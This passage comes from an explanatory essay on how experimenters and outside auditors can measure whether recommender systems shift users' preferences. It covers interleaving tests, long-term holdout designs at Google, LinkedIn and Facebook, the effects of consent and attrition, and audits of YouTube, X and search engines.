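The agreement was weaker at Airbnb. In 29 pairs of experiments, interleaving and A/B tests pointed in the same direction 82% of the time, with a correlation of 0.6. Zhang and colleagues looked into the mismatches and traced one to a new ranker that moved some listings up to serve a goal besides bookings. Bookings stayed level in the A/B test, but the new ranker did clearly worse in the interleaving test because its listings looked worse beside the old ranker's.

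DoorDash illustrates the same problem with a job offer. Someone choosing between salaries of $50,000 and $100,000 a year will take the higher one, but someone offered only $50,000 might accept it. People normally see one feed at a time, so a preference that appears only in a direct comparison may have little effect on what they do. Spotify's *What is Interleaving?* therefore describes follow-up A/B tests as common practice for outcomes such as retention and session length.

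### Both rankers act on the same person

DoorDash also describes a problem with speed. Suppose ranker B finds better restaurants than ranker A but takes 40% longer. The app has to wait for both rankings before it can merge them, so B's delay slows down the whole list. Users may then tap less on both rankers' items, and B can still win. An interleaving test compares items within a list, so it can't detect harm that affects the whole list.

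A change in the user's tastes has the same effect. Whatever A has done to a person over the past six months, that person brings the same tastes to A's items and B's items. In the choice formula that Carroll and colleagues used in their simulations, if two equally common dishes $x_A$ and $x_B$ are on offer, the chance of picking B's dish is

$$P(\text{B's dish}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u \cdot x_B \,-\, u \cdot x_A)}}$$

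where $u \cdot x$ is again a dish's value to the user and $\beta$ her consistency. There is only one $u$ in the formula, and it is the user's preference at the moment of choosing. Nothing in it depends on how she came to have that preference or what she would have wanted under another policy.

Suppose ranker A always puts ramen first, B always puts curry first, and the interleaving test offers one of each. With $\beta = 1$, the same user could give these results:

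| User's history | Value of ramen | Value of curry | Picks ramen | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using the app | 1.60 | 2.00 | 40% | B |
| Six months of A | 2.85 | 2.00 | 70% | A |
| Six months of B | 1.60 | 2.45 | 30% | B |
| Six months of a feed that promotes both | 2.60 | 3.00 | 40% | B |

She originally preferred curry, but six months of A changed her preference to ramen, so A now wins the test by 70 to 30. A company that ran the test only then would conclude that A suits her better, which is true of her present tastes. If the company had started with B, the same test would have favored B by the same margin.

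The last row shows a different failure. The feed has made her much fonder of both dishes, but the test result has not changed because it depends only on the difference between the two values. If two rankers both increase people's appetite for political quarrels and both serve plenty of them, no interleaving test between them will reveal the increase.

Real rankers usually learn from the user's history. After six months of A, that history is full of ramen, so a version of B that uses it will start recommending ramen too. The test may then end in a tie, or B may even win if it is better at using the history that A produced. Zhang and colleagues saw something like this in a related method they call counterfactual evaluation. Each user sees only one ranker's results, but the system also computes what the other would have shown and compares where each placed the listing that the user booked. When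 the rankers differed greatly in how well they used recent activity, the stronger one benefited from engagement that the weaker one had generated. Interleaved rankers share a user's history in the same way, so the same change in taste could lead to a win for A, a tie or a win for B.

*Online Evaluation Methods for the Causal Effect of Recommendations* (2021) makes the related criticism that earlier interleaving methods evaluate how accurately rankings reflect what users want, but not what the recommendations cause. With those methods, A gets the same credit whether a man would have cooked ramen anyway or cooks it only because A suggested it.

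Even if the interleaving test ran for six months, it could not measure the induced preference shift of A relative to B, which requires $u_H(A)$ and $u_H(B)$. Everyone in the test would see a mixture of A and B, so their later preferences would reflect that mixture, and the test would produce neither quantity. DoorDash acknowledges that showing each user both alternatives means giving up on measuring long-term effects.

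This insensitivity to the past is an advantage when choosing between rankers. Experimenters worry about carry-over, the effect of an earlier exposure on later responses. If an earlier experiment left one group of users keener than another, and a new A/B test reused the same groups, the old difference would look like a new effect. At Airbnb, a fresh coin toss at every search keeps a user's old group from deciding which ranker goes first. Bi and colleagues similarly describe interleaving as immune to pre-existing differences between groups, because it has no separate groups. But this design also removes the differences someone would need to measure how a past policy changed people.

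### One test for groups with different histories

Repeating the interleaving test on different dates would show whether a user's choices had changed, but not whether the policy caused the change. The choices might have changed under another policy too, for example because ramen became fashionable.

A better use of interleaving is as a common test after users have been exposed to different policies. The experimenter randomly assigns some users to policy A and others to policy B for six months, then shows both groups the same interleaved lists and compares their picks. The outcome is the difference between the groups, regardless of which ranker wins. In the example, ramen makes up 70% of picks after A and 30% after B, a difference of 40 percentage points. This is an inference from how the two kinds of experiment work, and there seems to be no published test of it on a real platform.

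DoorDash already does something similar to solve its speed problem, which comparisons within a list miss. It sets aside a random group of users who don't get mixed lists and compares the app's performance for them with its performance for the interleaved group.

The exam would have to differ from ordinary interleaving. Its lists must ignore everything the users did during the six months. Otherwise the ramen group would see more ramen in the exam, and the gap would reflect both how the users had changed and what the system had learned about them. The exam should also be short, because each list might itself change people's tastes.

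The exam can't drop the occasions when nobody taps, as DoorDash does. Dropping them is fairly harmless in an ordinary interleaving test, because both rankers lose the same occasions, but in the exam it could create a false shift. Suppose A has changed nobody's tastes but has bored the curry lovers so badly that they ignore the app. The people still tapping in A's group would mostly be ramen lovers, so A would appear to have shifted the group's tastes toward ramen. To avoid this, the analyst would have to count everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who tapped nothing or had left.

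The lists should also include dishes that neither policy promotes. If both policies made people fonder of ramen and curry, choices between those two might not reveal it, but people would choose each of them over salad more often. To detect a shift common to both policies, the experiment would also need a third group on a policy that promotes neither dish.

The exam is less sensitive than ordinary interleaving because it compares different people. It keeps some of interleaving's advantage because each person's score is a share of their picks and doesn't depend on how much they tap overall. If everyone makes one choice between ramen and curry, and the choices are close to evenly split, detecting a gap of two percentage points requires about 9,800 users in each group. A large platform could easily find that many users and finish the exam in a day. Most of the effort would go into the six months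 before it, when the platform has to keep each group on its own policy.

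## The case for keeping users on one version for months

The argument for keeping users on one version for months is that some effects build up over time, so the treatment has to last long enough to produce them. If it takes weeks of ramen to create a taste for it, the operator has to randomly assign some people to weeks of ramen and others to something else.

The clearest evidence that duration matters comes from Pandora, an internet radio service. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora kept nine groups on schedules of three to twelve ads an hour. Many slots went unfilled, so the heaviest schedule delivered only a little over twice as many ads as the lightest. Listeners who got more ads listened less, and after 21 months this response was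 three times as strong as a one-month test would have suggested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later Pandora experiment in which the effect on listening took more than a year to settle.

Most companies nevertheless rely on much shorter tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop where 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities largely agreed that long-run effects rarely have the opposite sign from short-run ones. In 95% of 200 Netflix tests, for example, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months. But launch decisions depend mostly on whether an effect is positive or negative, and measuring a preference shift requires an accurate estimate of its size.

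Changes to content quality are among the main exceptions, in which an early effect later reverses. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a random holdout group that kept the old ranking. Facebook did roughly the opposite to a random group of users by removing some of the ranking terms that penalized clickbait and other low-quality posts. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Researchers studying what a feed does to its users would want to test this kind of change.

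### Same page, different pasts

Suppose a search engine doubles the ads on its results pages for half of its users, and six months later the two halves click on ads at different rates. Part of the difference comes from one half having more ads on the page today. The rest may come from a change in the users themselves, if six months of extra ads affected how they treat ads.

Google's search ads group set out to separate the two. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, studied "ads blindness" and "ads sightedness", in which people become less or more inclined to click on ads. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain that running an ordinary A/B test for longer wasn't enough, because the immediate effect of a change was often much larger than the change in users and varied with the seasons and with other updates to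 the system. Even small variations could hide the change in users, and the group found them basically impossible to model away.

Their first solution was a *post-period*. When the treatment ends, the company gives both groups the same version and keeps comparing them. Since everyone now sees the same page, any remaining difference must come from what the groups saw before. Experimenters usually try to remove this carry-over, but here it is what they want to measure. Giving the same interleaved lists to people who have spent six months on different policies would also be a post-period, with specially chosen lists.

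A post-period produces no results until the treatment is over, and users may start to unlearn their new habits as soon as the post-period begins. Google therefore added the *cookie-cookie-day* design, named after the browser cookies it used to represent users. One group of cookies gets the new version throughout. Each day, Google also gives the new version, for that day only, to a fresh random sample from a large pool of cookies that normally get the old version. Both groups see the new version on the day they are compared, but the first has used it for weeks, while the second has almost always had the old one. Google can track how the difference develops while the treatment is still running.

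Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads in this way. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, which depended on the quality of the ads they had been seeing. A simple curve described the process reasonably well:

$$L(t) = \alpha\,(1 - e^{-\beta t})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the final size of the change and $\beta$ is its speed. The final size differed from one system change to another, but a single speed fitted all ten, so a company can forecast the final effect before users finish changing. If $\beta$ were 0.025 per day, users would have completed half of the change after 28 days and 89% of it after 90, and the company could divide a 90-day measurement by 0.89 to estimate the final effect. But the speed has to come from earlier long experiments on the same kind of product, and Pandora's listeners took far longer than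 this to settle.

The effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50% over two years. It reports that the change was good for both users and the business. A company that depends on advertising would be unlikely to make such a cut because of a measurement it didn't trust. Hohnhold and colleagues also considered whether the effect might be an artifact of long-lived cookies. They ran control comparisons in which no effect should have appeared, and found that larger treatments produced larger effects. Ad quality also predicted users' reactions, and there is no obvious reason it would predict a cookie artifact.

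A test can measure a learning effect even when users' tastes haven't changed. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a test on Microsoft's msn.com home page that replaced a link to the Outlook.com website with a button that opened the Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28% and then fell quickly from day to day. The researchers think people kept clicking because they expected the old behavior, and stopped when they realized what the button did. Comparing users exposed to the button for a long time with users exposed for one day would have shown a large learning effect, but it would have reflected a corrected belief about the button.

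### When the system has learned too

The cookie-cookie-day design assumes that both groups see the same thing on the day of the comparison, but a personalized system recommends different things to each. It has learned from months of the long-treated users' responses to the new version, and from the one-day users' responses to the old one.

To see what the comparison then measures, write a user's average outcome today as $Y(v, p, u)$. The first entry is the version the user sees today, the second is the version under which the system gathered its data on the user, and the third is the version the user has been living with. Each entry is 0 for the old version and 1 for the new one. The total effect of months on the new version is $Y(1,1,1) - Y(0,0,0)$, and it splits into three parts:

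- The *direct effect*, $Y(1,0,0) - Y(0,0,0)$, comes from switching the version today and nothing else.
- The *user learning effect*, $Y(1,0,1) - Y(1,0,0)$, comes from the change in the user, with the system's personalization held fixed.
- The *personalization effect*, $Y(1,1,1) - Y(1,0,1)$, comes from what the system has learned, with the user held fixed.

Long-treated users have the outcome $Y(1,1,1)$ and one-day users have $Y(1,0,0)$. The difference between them is

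$$Y(1,1,1) - Y(1,0,0) = \underbrace{[Y(1,0,1) - Y(1,0,0)]}_{\text{user learning}} + \underbrace{[Y(1,1,1) - Y(1,0,1)]}_{\text{personalization}}$$

because $Y(1,0,1)$ cancels. The design therefore measures the sum of the two effects and can't separate them. A post-period has the same problem, since the system still remembers what each group did during the treatment. An ordinary long A/B test is less informative still, because it only gives the total.

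The sum can be very misleading. Suppose a film service starts labeling award-winning films, and nobody's tastes change. Film A has won an award, and people watch it 5% of the time when the service recommends it without the label and 20% of the time when it recommends it with the label. Film B has won no awards, and people watch it 10% of the time when the service recommends it, both before and after the labels are introduced.

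The system has recorded long-treated users watching film A 20% of the time, so it recommends A to them. It has recorded one-day users watching A 5% of the time when it had no label, so it recommends B to them. On the day of the comparison, both groups have the labels, but the long-treated users watch 20% of their recommendations and the one-day users watch 10%. The experimenter attributes the ten-point difference to learning, but all of it comes from the personalization effect.

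The error can also hide harm. Suppose the long-treated users have grown tired of the labels and now watch film A only 15% of the time, down from 20%. That is still better than B's 10%, so the system keeps recommending A, and the comparison shows a gain of five points even though these users have become less likely to watch A.

Holding personalization fixed doesn't fully solve the problem in this second case. With the system's old data, both groups would get film B and watch it 10% of the time, so the user learning effect would be zero. With the new data, both would get film A, and the effect would be minus five. The size of a user learning effect therefore depends on which recommendations the experimenter uses to measure it, unless the change in users has the same effect on the outcome whatever the system shows. An experimenter can detect a change in taste only if the system shows the items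 that users' tastes have changed about.

Google has observed the problem in one of its ad recommendation systems. In several cookie-cookie-day studies, it measured user learning first with personalization on and then with it off, so that past behavior no longer affected which ads people saw. The two measurements differed even after Google adjusted for the extra learning it expected between them, and the gap was larger where the system's data on the two groups differed more. Google reports this difference in data in a proprietary unit, so outsiders can't tell how large the error would be elsewhere.

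### Holding the system still

The simplest remedy is to turn personalization off, at least during the measurement, but this makes the service worse in the meantime. Three other designs keep some personalization and are meant to construct the missing outcome $Y(1,0,1)$, the outcome for a user who has lived with the new version but is served by a system that has learned only from use of the old one.

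| Group | Version today | System's data on the user | Version the user has lived with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term control | Old | Old | Old |
| Long-treated | New | New | New |
| One-day | New | Old | Old |
| Switch | New | Borrowed from a similar user on the old version | New |
| Freeze | New | From before the experiment | New |

In the *Switch* design, an extra group gets the new version for months, but each member's recommendations are based on someone else's data. The experimenter takes that data from the user in the one-day pool whose behavior before the experiment was most similar to the member's. The difference between the Switch group and the one-day group estimates user learning, and the difference between the long-treated group and the Switch group estimates personalization. The remaining bias comes from imperfect matches. Two people who behaved alike in January may behave differently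 by June even on the same version, and any such mismatch is added to the learning estimate and subtracted from the personalization estimate. Matches should improve as the pool grows.

The *Freeze* design is easier to run because it bases the extra group's recommendations on each member's own history from before the experiment. But this means the frozen group's recommendations can reflect what its members did six months ago, when the one-day users' reflect what they did last week. If people watch fewer of their recommendations because these are out of date, the new version will seem to have made them less interested.

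The *Clustered* design needs no extra group. It sorts users into fixed clusters and bases each person's recommendations on the behavior of the whole cluster, so long-treated and one-day users in the same cluster get nearly the same recommendations. Each user still slightly influences the cluster's data, but this influence is smaller in larger clusters, and the system can reduce it further by leaving a user's own history out of that user's recommendations. The design can't measure the personalization effect, and it measures user learning correctly only if the effects of learning and personalization add together, which they don't in the case of the tired film-watchers.

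The paper that proposed these designs tested them on 4,000 simulated film-watchers whose tastes never changed. The standard cookie-cookie-day comparison showed positive learning, while Switch, Freeze and Clustered all gave estimates close to the correct value of zero. The Clustered design overstated the direct effect, because labels help more when the system recommends more award-winning films. The simulation somewhat favored the new designs. Its users fell into four distinct clusters, which made matching easy, and their tastes stayed constant, so frozen histories never became outdated.

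A second simulation included real user learning. The new version's direct effect was +5, personalization eventually added 1, and user learning eventually subtracted 3, but personalization took effect three times as fast as learning. The simulation's formulas put learning at about −0.35 and personalization at +0.31 after five days, so the standard comparison, which combines the two, would show almost nothing. By day 40 it would show about −0.95, when the actual change from learning was −1.9. With separate measurements of each effect, 40 days of data were enough to estimate the final values accurately. That accuracy depends on knowing the correct shape of the curves, and the simulation used the same shape to generate the data and to analyze them.

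All of these designs also assume that the company doesn't retrain its models on data from the experiment. Such retraining is a source of error, which *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) examines in live tests.

### Months at LinkedIn, years at Facebook

LinkedIn has used Google's design with logged-in members instead of cookies. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment that varied the minimum gap between ads in the feed from 3 to 9 (the usual gap was 6). LinkedIn assigned about a million members to each gap for around three months. For comparison, about 50 million other members each had a 0.42% chance of getting an altered gap and otherwise got the usual one.

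Members consistently shown dense ads became less likely to click on them than members who saw the same density only occasionally, while members consistently shown sparse ads became more likely to click. These changes were much smaller than the immediate effects of showing more or fewer ads. Most of the long-term effects at LinkedIn were still developing when the researchers reported them, which may explain the apparent conflict with Pandora's result. Daily users had settled quickly, but less active members were changing more slowly. Someone who opens the app once a month has only about three exposures in three months, so even this experiment was short for such members. If LinkedIn's ad models learn from each member's clicks, its figures also include some personalization.

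In a much older experiment, Facebook has kept a random 0.5% of its users almost entirely free of ads since 2013, assigning them when they sign up. Kellogg Insight's *Everyone Hates Ads on Social Media. Or Do They?* (2026) puts the group at roughly 14.5 million people and explains that companies keep such groups partly to detect when ads start to damage the product. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) used the experiment to compare how much users with and without ads value Facebook. Five of the seven researchers worked at Meta, Facebook's owner, during the research.

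In spring 2022, the researchers surveyed 53,166 users in 13 countries. Each user got one offer, between $5 and $100, to give up Facebook for a month, and the researchers carried out a random 2% of the choices so that people had a reason to answer honestly. The median price was $31.95 for users without ads and $31.04 for users with them. The 95% interval for the difference ran from $3.06 lower with ads to $1.25 higher. But users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so time spent and stated value led to different conclusions about the effect of ads in the nine-year experiment.

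The survey can't establish that years of ads left people's preferences unchanged, because users answered while still in their experimental conditions. The comparison therefore combines the effect of current ads with the effect of past ones. Current ads might lower the value of Facebook to users, while years of practice at ignoring ads raise it again. A post-period, in which both groups see the same number of ads for a few weeks before answering the question, could separate the two effects.

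### Cost

Each of Google's long-term studies typically took about three months and supplied one data point for its models of user learning. Hohnhold and colleagues note how odd it is to have "extremely small data" at Google. The one-day groups also require a large pool of users. If LinkedIn draws its members once a day, only about 210,000 people in a pool of 50 million get the altered gap on any given day. Workshop participants also told Sigerson and colleagues that maintaining an old version takes engineering work and that the people kept on it miss out on improvements.

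Sadeghi and colleagues offer a cheaper method that needs only an ordinary A/B test. It measures the gap between treatment and control early on, measures it again later, and attributes the change in the gap to user learning:

$$\hat\delta = (T_{\text{late}} - C_{\text{late}}) - (T_{\text{early}} - C_{\text{early}})$$

Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general rise in December, cancels out in the comparison. But if the new version has a different effect in December than in June, the method counts that difference as learning. Sadeghi and colleagues say this is rarely large enough to matter at Microsoft, whereas Hohnhold and colleagues designed their experiments to account for it. Both may be right about their own tests. Seasonal effects change little over a few weeks, but a six-month study of preferences covers half the year and has to detect a small effect. The method also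 can't separate user learning from personalization, since both make the gap between the groups grow or shrink.

Estimates from ordinary records, which are even easier to get than experimental data, can have the wrong sign. At Pandora, Goli and colleagues applied several standard statistical methods to data on the ads that listeners happened to receive. The results implied that more ads would reduce paid subscriptions, but the experiment showed that more ads increased them. This doesn't count against exploration logs with known propensities, because those logs are randomized.

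Another difficulty is that a version rarely stays the same for six months. Sigerson and colleagues note that engineers keep updating it, and that a learning algorithm changes as it collects data even if nobody edits it. The company therefore measures the effect of a sequence of policies. The comparison is still valid, but the company has to record the sequence, or nobody will be able to say what shifted users' preferences or relative to which baseline.

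### People who leave

In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn that unstable cookies and the loss of users can distort long tests. Someone who clears their cookies looks like a new user and may land in the other group. After several months, both groups contain people who have used both versions, which makes the difference between the versions look smaller than it is. Assigning versions by logged-in account largely avoids this problem.

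User accounts don't solve the problem of people quitting. The Facebook survey reached only users who had been active in the previous month. If ads had driven away the people who disliked them most, those who remained in the ads group would be unusually tolerant of ads, and their valuations would make ads look less harmful than they are. Analysts can record zero clicks for everyone who has left, but they can't fill in preferences this way, because someone who deletes a recipe app still prefers some dishes to others. The experimenter would have to contact that person outside the app and ask about their preferences.

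*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a service that some users join and others leave. A new algorithm changes who stays, and until the mix of users settles, test results are a biased guide to long-term performance. A company forecasting its business needs to include the change in mix, but a researcher measuring induced preference shift needs to separate it out, because the average taste of a service's users can change a great deal without any one user's taste changing.

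### Consent

People in Facebook's no-ads group don't know they are in it, which helps the experiment because someone who knew might value the service differently. The survey respondents accepted terms and conditions for the cash offers, but they can't have knowingly agreed to spend nine years in one group or the other.

The best-known dispute about such experiments concerns a one-week study of emotional contagion, the spread of moods from one person to another. Researchers at Facebook and Cornell University published it in 2014. In January 2012, Facebook had withheld some positive posts from the feeds of one group of users and some negative posts from the feeds of another, in an experiment with about 689,000 people. Users who saw fewer positive posts then wrote fewer positive words themselves, by about one word in a thousand.

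For consent, Facebook relied on the general data policy that users accept when they sign up. Critics objected that this was not informed consent, because nobody had told users about the study or let them refuse. The journal *PNAS* published an expression of concern on similar grounds, but noted that the federal rules on human research did not bind a private company. Defenders, including the bioethicist Michelle Meyer, replied that Facebook constantly changes everyone's feed without asking, so it makes little sense to object only when a company compares two versions to learn their effects.

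That reply is persuasive when nobody knows which version is better. It is weaker when the experimenters suspect that one version changes people for the worse and keep them on it for months to find out. Much depends on whether the experimental treatment gives people more or less of the suspected harm than they would otherwise get. Facebook's no-ads users and the YouTube viewers who saw fewer tabloid-style videos got less. The Facebook users who lost some of their protection against clickbait got more, for two years. A study of preference shifts can often avoid increasing anyone's exposure by comparing the current feed with a gentler one.

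Asking each user for consent would limit the study to people who agree to take part, and describing its purpose might change how they behave. A company could instead announce that it runs long experiments and let people opt out, which would lose fewer participants. It would also need a rule for ending an experiment early. Microsoft ended its test of the mail button midway because the button was confusing people. Such a rule would be harder to write for an experiment on preferences, because people who have come to want what a feed gives them may have no complaints.

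## The case for measurement from outside the company

Nearly all the evidence from long experiments comes from the companies that ran them. Those companies chose what to measure, when to stop and what to publish, and each choice can change the conclusion. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, for example, watch time was down after three weeks and up after three months. A company may also prefer not to publish a finding that it has made its users angrier or more partisan. Supporters of outside measurement therefore want more *audits*, which are studies of a system by people who don't run it.

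Boutopoulou (2026) gives a current example in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*. Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits for teenagers in the United States, and somebody has to find out whether the limits work. But X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024. Boutopoulou was the lead author of a British taskforce's report on the problem. Gardener (2026), summarizing the report in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, writes that researchers still face significant barriers to the data they need.

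Outsiders can't reprogram a feed, but they can create accounts, recruit volunteers and, in Europe, ask for a company's records.

### Automated accounts

An automated account, or bot, is software that logs in, picks items by a rule and records what the system shows it. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used bots to test whether YouTube steers people towards partisan videos. Earlier bot audits had found that blindly following the recommendations led to slanted videos. Those audits couldn't show whether a real person would have watched equally slanted videos without the recommendations.

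Hosseinmardi and colleagues started from the browsing records of a large American panel. They selected 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, of which 32 were centrist and 93 contained far-right videos to varying degrees. For each history, four bots played the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then played the real user's next 60 videos. The other three followed the recommendations:

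- One always took the first video in the sidebar.
- One took a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar.
- One took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage.

The researchers could choose which bot followed which rule instead of assigning the rules at random, because the bots had identical histories, which left no differences for randomization to even out. They repeated most comparisons because YouTube's recommendations vary somewhat even between identical accounts.

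The bots that followed the recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had watched. In a regression that controlled for earlier viewing, the baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the first sidebar video and 0.016 for random sidebar videos, on a scale where one standard deviation is 0.08. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003. This is good evidence that in early 2023, YouTube's desktop recommendations were more moderate than what its most partisan viewers were watching.

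The researchers also draw a conclusion about preferences. They define a user's preference as whatever the recommendations don't account for:

$$\hat y^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{user}} - y^{\text{bot}}$$

where $y$ is the partisanship of the videos watched. Since this is positive, they conclude that users' own preferences mostly determine what they watch. But suppose one man arrived at YouTube already fond of far-right videos, and another acquired the same taste from two years of recommendations. If both now watch the same videos, the bots will replay the same history and produce the same gap. The method attributes the second man's taste to him and none of it to YouTube. His history also includes videos he found through recommendations, so it isn't a record of what he would have watched without them.

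A second experiment measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations adjust when a user's viewing changes. Bots played 30 far-right videos, then videos from a centrist user's history. Far-right videos had nearly disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. A longer far-right history slowed the homepage's adjustment but not the sidebar's.

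Bots can measure how fast the recommender updates, which helps separate personalization from user learning. Using a bot holds the user fixed while the system's data change, so any change in the bot's recommendations comes from the system. For the same reason, bots can't measure user learning, since playing 120 far-right videos doesn't make a bot want more of them. Bots can show what a policy would recommend to a person, but measuring how those recommendations change what the person wants requires human participants.

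### Donated feeds

Other audits study real people's feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking selected with those in a reverse-chronological timeline. The ranking amplified emotionally charged tweets hostile to other groups, and users said these made them feel worse. Overall, users only slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked timeline, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it selected. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the same ranking made people spend more time on the platform. A company that judged its ranking only by time spent would have missed these reactions.

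In a *feed donation*, volunteers let researchers record what their feeds contain. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. A browser extension collected posts from each person's Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and from their For You feed, which X's algorithm ranks. A survey measured how important 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring, were to each participant. A language model labeled the values each post expressed.

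The researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to each participant and by how often they appeared in posts from accounts the participant followed. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.30, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. They then ranked the values by how strongly the algorithm promoted posts expressing them, and the correlation with participants' own rankings fell to −0.15. It was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. Participants thought the algorithm was slightly aligned with their values, so asking users what their feed promotes is a poor substitute for recording it.

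Replies are probably part of the explanation. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with theirs (a correlation of −0.07). X's old weights also heavily favored replies. If people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm counts this as interest, it will show them more posts to argue with. But the evidence for this step is thin. The researchers had 961 labeled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and if the reported 6.8% share of replies applies to these, only about 65 were replies.

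404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) and Petrova's *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (2026) describe the same paper, which *PNAS* published on August 17, 2026. Readers could mistake them for coverage of two studies, because the 404 Media headline is about content that makes people angry, while Petrova's article, published three months later, is about values. The paper includes a preregistered replication with a second round of data collection, which again found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The paper therefore supports the difference between the parties better than the claim that X's algorithm works against everyone's values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper by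 stating that people engage more with content they disagree with. The paper found the opposite for likes and reposts.

After the paper came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, replied that the finding was out of date. According to 404 Media, Bier wrote that X had recently boosted predicted replies to friends' posts 15-fold, and that this had cut anger-provoking content by an order of magnitude. That may well be true, but Bier's post gave only the company's own figure, and outsiders would have to collect a new set of feeds to check it.

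Feed donation doesn't randomize anything, and Epstein told 404 Media that the study was observational. The study can't show whether Democrats saw more posts that went against their values because they replied to such posts or because X had more of them. It also measured each person's values only once. If years on X had changed someone's values, the researchers would have compared the feed with the changed values.

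### Powermeter and performative power

A browser extension can also change what its user sees, which lets outsiders run a randomized experiment without the company's cooperation. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built Powermeter, an extension that rearranges search results on Google and Bing. For each search, the extension chose an arrangement at random, such as swapping the first result with the second or third, and recorded which result the participant clicked. More than 80 people used it for their everyday searches over five months, making about 57,000 queries.

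When Powermeter moved Google's top result down one place, that result got 42% fewer clicks. When it moved the result down two places, the result lost more than half its clicks. When the extension also added ads or shopping boxes, on searches where Google normally shows them, the loss was 66%. The effect of position was even larger on Bing, but participants used Bing so little that the estimate is imprecise.

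The researchers chose these arrangements because of an antitrust case. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for pushing rival shopping-comparison services down its search results and giving its own service a prominent box. The case depended partly on how much traffic such a change can redirect, and Powermeter imitates the change to measure that effect.

The quantity they set out to measure is called *performative power*, which Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, defined as how much a company can change people's behavior by changing its algorithm. For a search engine it is

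$$P = \max_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E\,\bigl|\,z_i(a) - z_i(a_0)\,\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of searches, $a_0$ is the current arrangement and $a$ is one of a set of alternatives. The outcome $z_i(a)$ is 1 if, under arrangement $a$, the user making search $i$ clicks the result that Google ranked first, and 0 otherwise. For each alternative, the formula averages the size of the change in outcome from $a_0$ over all searches. It then takes the largest of these averages.

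An experiment can't measure performative power directly, because each search happens under only one arrangement, but it can provide a lower bound. Suppose people click the top result in 50 of every 100 searches. A 42% drop leaves 29, so the click rate falls by 21 percentage points and performative power is at least 0.21. It could be higher because Google might have a more effective arrangement that nobody tested. It could also be higher because changes in opposite directions cancel in the difference between two click rates but not in the formula for performative power.

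Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, use *steering* to mean that a platform makes people easier to predict instead of getting better at predicting them. Hardt and colleagues prove that a company's performative power limits how much it can gain from steering, under a smoothness condition on how the company scores its predictions. A company with little performative power therefore has little to gain from the kind of user tampering that appeared in simulations.

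The definition does not specify the outcome $z$. If $z$ were a user's preference six months from now, the formula would give the largest average size of the induced preference shift relative to the current policy. It would count shifts in opposite directions that cancel out in a signed average.

Powermeter measures a much more immediate effect, a click a few seconds after the random choice. The next search brings a new random choice for the same person, so everyone gets the same mixture of arrangements, as in ordinary exploration traffic. Someone searching for a ramen recipe may click a different website because it has moved to the top, but she wanted ramen before the results appeared and still wants it afterward. The 42% measures steering at the moment of choice and does not measure whether she will prefer the new website next month.

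An extension could also run the longer experiment, keeping each volunteer on one arrangement for months and ending with a post-period. Stanford HAI reports that Epstein's team has already built an extension that reorders feeds according to users' stated values. The difficulty is finding enough volunteers. With 40 people in each group, each making one choice between two nearly equally popular options, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 31 percentage points or more. Having each person make more choices would help, but differences between people would limit the improvement. An extension also can't change what volunteers see in phone apps.

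### Estimation without randomization

In *Causal Inference out of Control*, Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) ask whether outsiders can measure a platform's influence without any randomization. This is hard because platforms recommend what people already watch. If heavy viewers of cooking videos get more cooking recommendations, their later viewing may be due to the recommendations or to their existing interest in cooking.

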